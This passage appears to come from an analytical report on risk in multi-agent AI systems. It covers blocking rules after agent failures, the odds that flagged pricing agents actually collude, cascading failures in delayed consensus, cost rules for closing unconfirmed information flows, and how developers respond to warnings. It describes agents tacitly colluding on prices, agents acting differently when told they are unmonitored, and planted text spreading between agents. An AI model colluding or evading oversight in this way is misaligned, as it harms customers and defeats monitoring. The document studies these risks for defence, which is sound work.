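Narayanan and Nagaraj call the penalties of 15 and 5 "calibration choices" and require only that a failed agent count for more than a blocked one. The paper does not derive the numbers from measurements, such as records of past failures.

The choice of penalties affects which agents look most dangerous. In the paper's example, an agent that formats reports has an inherent risk of 4.8. With one failed and two blocked agents upstream, its composite risk is 29.8, just above the 29.0 of a working agent that reports the bank's capital. If the penalties were 10 for a failed agent and 2 for a blocked one, the formatter would score 18.8, well below the other agent.

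Narayanan and Nagaraj block an agent if any agent upstream has failed, rather than using the composite score to decide which agents to stop. They prove that this rule blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure. The proof doesn't depend on the penalties. It concerns paths in a graph, so it doesn't show that the blocked agents would have done anything wrong.

Their simulation of 17 agents, which used no language model, can't show this either. When they forced one agent to fail, the rule blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running, as the proof guarantees. A separate monitor then detected unusual reasoning in the failed agent and the six blocked ones, but the researchers had added artificial changes to the data for exactly those seven agents.

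The blocking rule is also severe in a system with loops. Once the support desk's graph includes customers' replies, every agent is downstream of every other, so one failed test would stop the whole desk. To justify a penalty of 15, or a rule that stops everything downstream, a company would need to know how often agents have gone wrong after an upstream failure.

### From "could collude" to "likely to collude"

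An analysis of rival pricing agents may show that they could collude. How strongly this suggests that they will collude depends on how many other agents could also collude.

Let *C* mean that a pair of agents colludes and *F* that the analysis flags the pair as able to. If the analysis is sound, every colluding pair is flagged, so

Pr(*C* | *F*) = Pr(*C*) / Pr(*F*).

Suppose 2% of the pairs of agents in a marketplace collude, and the analysis flags all of them. If it flags 90% of all pairs, a flagged pair has a 2.2% chance of colluding, barely higher than the chance for a pair picked at random. If it flags only 5% of pairs, the chance rises to 40%. A possible flow is therefore a much stronger warning in a system where few agents should be connected than in an open marketplace where everyone can see everyone's prices and nearly every pair could collude.

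Showing that a risk is likely, and not just possible, requires observing what the agents do. The department's summary explains that agents can collude without being instructed to and without exchanging messages, for example by matching each other's price rises instead of undercutting them. It suggests watching for synchronised price changes and for bids that reinforce each other. It also suggests honeypot evaluations, which test whether agents behave differently when told that nobody is monitoring them.

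These observations can mislead. Prices in the mug market rise together whenever demand rises, even if the agents compete. An agent that behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching might be willing to hide collusion, but it might also be cutting corners in some unrelated way.

A controlled test would give better evidence. In an ordinary week, an experimenter could let A's agent learn that B will charge £6. A's most profitable price for that week is £4.50, which earns £40.50. If A's agent charges £6 instead and earns £36, it has given up £4.50 of profit, perhaps because it expects B to keep its price high too. The experimenter could then make B undercut A. If A's agent also responds by holding its price down for several weeks, it is behaving as tacit collusion requires.

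Repeating this with many fresh pairs would show how often such behaviour occurs, but only for the models and instructions tested. The structural analysis is more useful for ruling out collusion, because agents with no shared market and no channel between them have no means to collude, if the model includes every channel.

### Connectivity and cascading failures

Adding links to a system can raise or lower risk, so the number of links is not a simple warning sign. In simulations by Gregory and colleagues, fewer sensitive labels spread in denser graphs. But Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* that more connections can make a failure spread further.

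They studied agents, such as robots, that have to agree on a time to meet. Each agent *i* keeps an estimate *x*ᵢ and continually moves it towards the estimates of the agents it is linked to. The information arrives after a delay *τ*, and random disturbances push the estimates around:

d*x*ᵢ(*t*) = Σⱼ *k*ᵢⱼ [*x*ⱼ(*t* − *τ*) − *x*ᵢ(*t* − *τ*)] d*t* + *b* d*w*ᵢ(*t*).

Here *k*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between agents *i* and *j*, and *b* is the size of the disturbances *w*ᵢ. An agent fails if its estimate strays too far from the group's average.

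With no delay, more links would help the agents agree. With a delay, every agent corrects itself using old information, and an agent with many links makes large corrections. It can overshoot, and the others then react to the overshoot. The group settles only if

*τ* < π / (2*λ*),

where *λ* is a number calculated from the links that grows as the connections become stronger. For agents in a line, with links of strength 1, *λ* is always below 4, so a delay of up to about 0.39 time units is safe for a line of any length. For a group in which everyone is linked to everyone, *λ* equals the number of agents. With 20 agents, the limit is 0.079, about a fifth as long.

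The danger also grows quickly as a fully linked group approaches its limit. With a delay of 0.05, Liu and colleagues' formula gives each agent's estimate 5.6 times as much variance in a group of 30 as in a group of 20, and a group of 32 would never settle.

The layout also affects where the risk is greatest. In a line, the risk is concentrated around the agent that failed. In a fully linked group, it is the same for all the remaining agents. In a star, the central agent, which is the only one the others are linked to, has the highest risk.

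These results don't contradict those of Gregory and colleagues, because a direct link in their simulation replaces a relay, whereas each link in the meeting problem adds another source of outdated corrections. Neither study used language models, and agents that exchange text do not simply average numbers.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) studied disclosure among agents that use language models. The rate at which private information reached an agent added by the arrangement varied from 0% to 52.2%, depending on who could communicate with whom, but the overall rate of unauthorised spread stayed between 84.3% and 86.0%. More elaborate arrangements were not consistently worse. A company using the number of links as a warning sign would therefore first have to say which harm it was worried about.

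### When to act on an unconfirmed flow

A company doesn't need to confirm a flow before closing it. If *p* is the probability that the flow causes harm over some period, *H* is the cost of that harm and *K* is the cost of closing the flow, then closing it is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *K*.

Suppose the support desk's analysis flags the path from Intake through the notes to Mailer. All the numbers here are invented. The company thinks there is a 60% chance that the flow is real and, if it is, a 10% chance that it will cause a leak within a year, so *p* is 6%. A leak would cost £50,000, including the harm to customers, so the expected harm is £3,000. Closing the path would cost £2,000, so the company should close it even though nobody has seen the flow occur. The break-even probability is £2,000 / £50,000, or 4%.

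The company could also spend £300 on test runs and close the path only if the runs confirm the flow. Whether this is better depends on how often the tests would detect a real flow.

| Option | Expected cost over the year |
|---|---|
| Leave the path open | £3,000 |
| Close it now | £2,000 |
| Test first, with an 80% chance of detecting a real flow | £1,860 |
| Test first, with a 50% chance of detecting a real flow | £2,400 |

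With the better test, the company pays £300 for the runs. It has a 48% chance of paying £2,000 to close a confirmed flow, and a 12% chance of missing a real one, which would cost £5,000 on average. The expected total is £300 + £960 + £600 = £1,860.

The weaker test isn't worth its £300 cost, because the company should close the path whatever the result. Even after a clean result, there would still be a 43% chance that the flow was real, and an expected harm of about £2,140.

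Closing a path may also leave much of the risk in place. If *p*′ is the probability of harm afterwards, the rule becomes

(*p* − *p*′) × *H* > *K*.

Suppose Planner usually passes on the same planted text as the notes, so closing only the path through the notes reduces the risk from 6% to 5.5%. This would save £250 a year, which does not justify the £2,000 cost. A filter at Mailer that reduced the risk to 0.5% would save £2,750 a year. The company should compare whole remedies, and cut nodes are a good place to look for them.

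The rule is less useful when its estimates are imprecise. If the company knows only that *p* lies between 1% and 10%, the break-even point of 4% falls inside the range and the rule doesn't settle the question. The rule is more helpful when one side is clearly larger. Agents with no need to communicate, like those in the Hugging Face incident, may lose little if each gets its own copy of a shared service, so even a small chance of serious harm would justify the change. At the support desk, a complete block between tickets and emails would leave the company unable to provide customer service, so only a very large expected harm would justify it.

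### How developers respond to alarms

Even a well-chosen warning has no effect if developers ignore it. Google and Facebook learned this from using static analysers on ordinary software.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from an analyser called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings, but developers fixed only 16%. Many of the faults were real but not important enough to spend time on.

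Google later judged its analysers by "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers see and choose not to act on. Even a correct warning counts as one if the developer doesn't understand it or doesn't care. Google wanted no more than about 10% of the warnings shown during code review to be effective false positives.

Facebook's experience shows that whether developers act on warnings depends on more than accuracy. According to Distefano and colleagues' *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), the company first ran its analyser Infer overnight and assigned the faults it found to developers. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, yet developers fixed almost none of the faults. The team then had Infer comment on each code change while its author was still working on it, and developers fixed more than 70% of the faults. The analysis and its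 rate of false alarms were the same, but the warnings now reached developers while they remembered the code and were already changing it.

The support desk's company could do the same with its configuration. When someone gives Mailer permission to write to the notes, the analyser could show that person the two new flows straight away, instead of adding them to a list of nine for the security team to read next month.

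This experience is in some tension with the rule for unconfirmed flows. The rule can justify closing a path with a 6% chance of causing harm, but developers who receive many warnings about leaks that occur 6% of the time will soon stop reading them. It can help to word the warning as a claim about the design, such as "Text from a ticket can now reach Mailer without passing through the filter in Planner", which the developer who has just changed the design can check in a few minutes. A prediction such as "Mailer will leak customer data" would usually be wrong.
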